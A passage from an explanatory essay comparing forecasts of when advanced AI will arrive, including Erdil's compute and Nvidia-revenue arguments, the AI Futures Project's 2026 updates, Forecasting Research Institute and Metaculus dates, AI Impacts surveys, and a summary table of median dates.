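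Past forecasters often assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer had written rules covering every contingency. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024 by predicting that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu reasoned roughly that language models could affect 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that each automated task would then cost about 15% less. Multiplying the three gives 0.7%. This estimate is reasonable for slightly better chatbots, but the 20% would be far too low if AI learned to do other kinds of work.

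The essay proposes reasoning from the human brain instead. Erdil takes 10^45 operations as an upper bound on the computation evolution needed to find the brain's learning algorithm, and guesses that AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. He expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the required amount is equally likely to be at any power of ten in the remaining range, that growth has about a 20% chance of reaching it. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, and concludes that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is at least 10%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely. This method can anticipate abilities that no trend line includes, but there is far less data to test it against.

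In the second essay, Erdil gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten. Here he extrapolated revenue instead of ability. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that scale. This would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing exponentially, but centuries if annualised revenue rose by a constant $20 billion each quarter. He chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much while experiments and real-world data remained scarce.

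Nvidia's growth has not slowed so far. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year. Annualised revenue therefore rose by an average of about $50 billion each quarter, and at the same growth rate it would reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032. METR's findings at Anthropic, if correct, also count against the essay, because Erdil did not expect a substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. But the Internet companies grew for ten years before their growth slowed, so 18 months of continued growth don't refute him.

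The essays are compatible, because AI could learn to do far more over the next 20 years than its current abilities suggest without learning most of it in the next three.

### What current forecasts predict

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. The forecasters all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

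They extended the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run, and got July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated led them to late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff reported led them to mid-2028. They got the earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the runs of their existing model in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which was how they read METR's estimate.

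The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on what happened at one company over the past year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model put the chance of such a large acceleration below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match the acceleration therefore selects the model's most extreme cases, and if the model is wrong in some other way, its new date will be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusions. Zvi, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

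The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates for a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median superforecaster considers 80% likely. The experts' figure is similar. If it is also about 80%, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% without that assumption, and their 50% date moves to the late 2050s.

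One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already looks too slow. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon was probably close to eight hours in September. This is a reason to suspect the panel's later dates are too late as well, but AGI by the panel's definition requires much more than software tasks.

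On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the site's definition of AGI as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which is lagging, so AI might do most remote work without meeting it. But it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so AI might also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. The site's forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI.

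The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of forecaster. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by AI Impacts. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance that by 2098 every occupation would be automated. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be 56 years after the first, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

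| Forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | November 2027, January 2029 or January 2030, depending on the forecaster |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
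| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Automation of every occupation | 2098 |

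The August forecast in the first row is about whether a company would prefer AI to its engineers if forced to choose. A company could have that preference without laying anyone off, because having both is better.

Forecasters also revise their dates often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* found that almost everyone it tracked who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, and that everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August.

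Some forecasts are too vague to score. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, doesn't define AGI. The report's scoring is otherwise unusually strict, counting a prediction as correct only if every condition was met. It graded the previous year's ten predictions as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.
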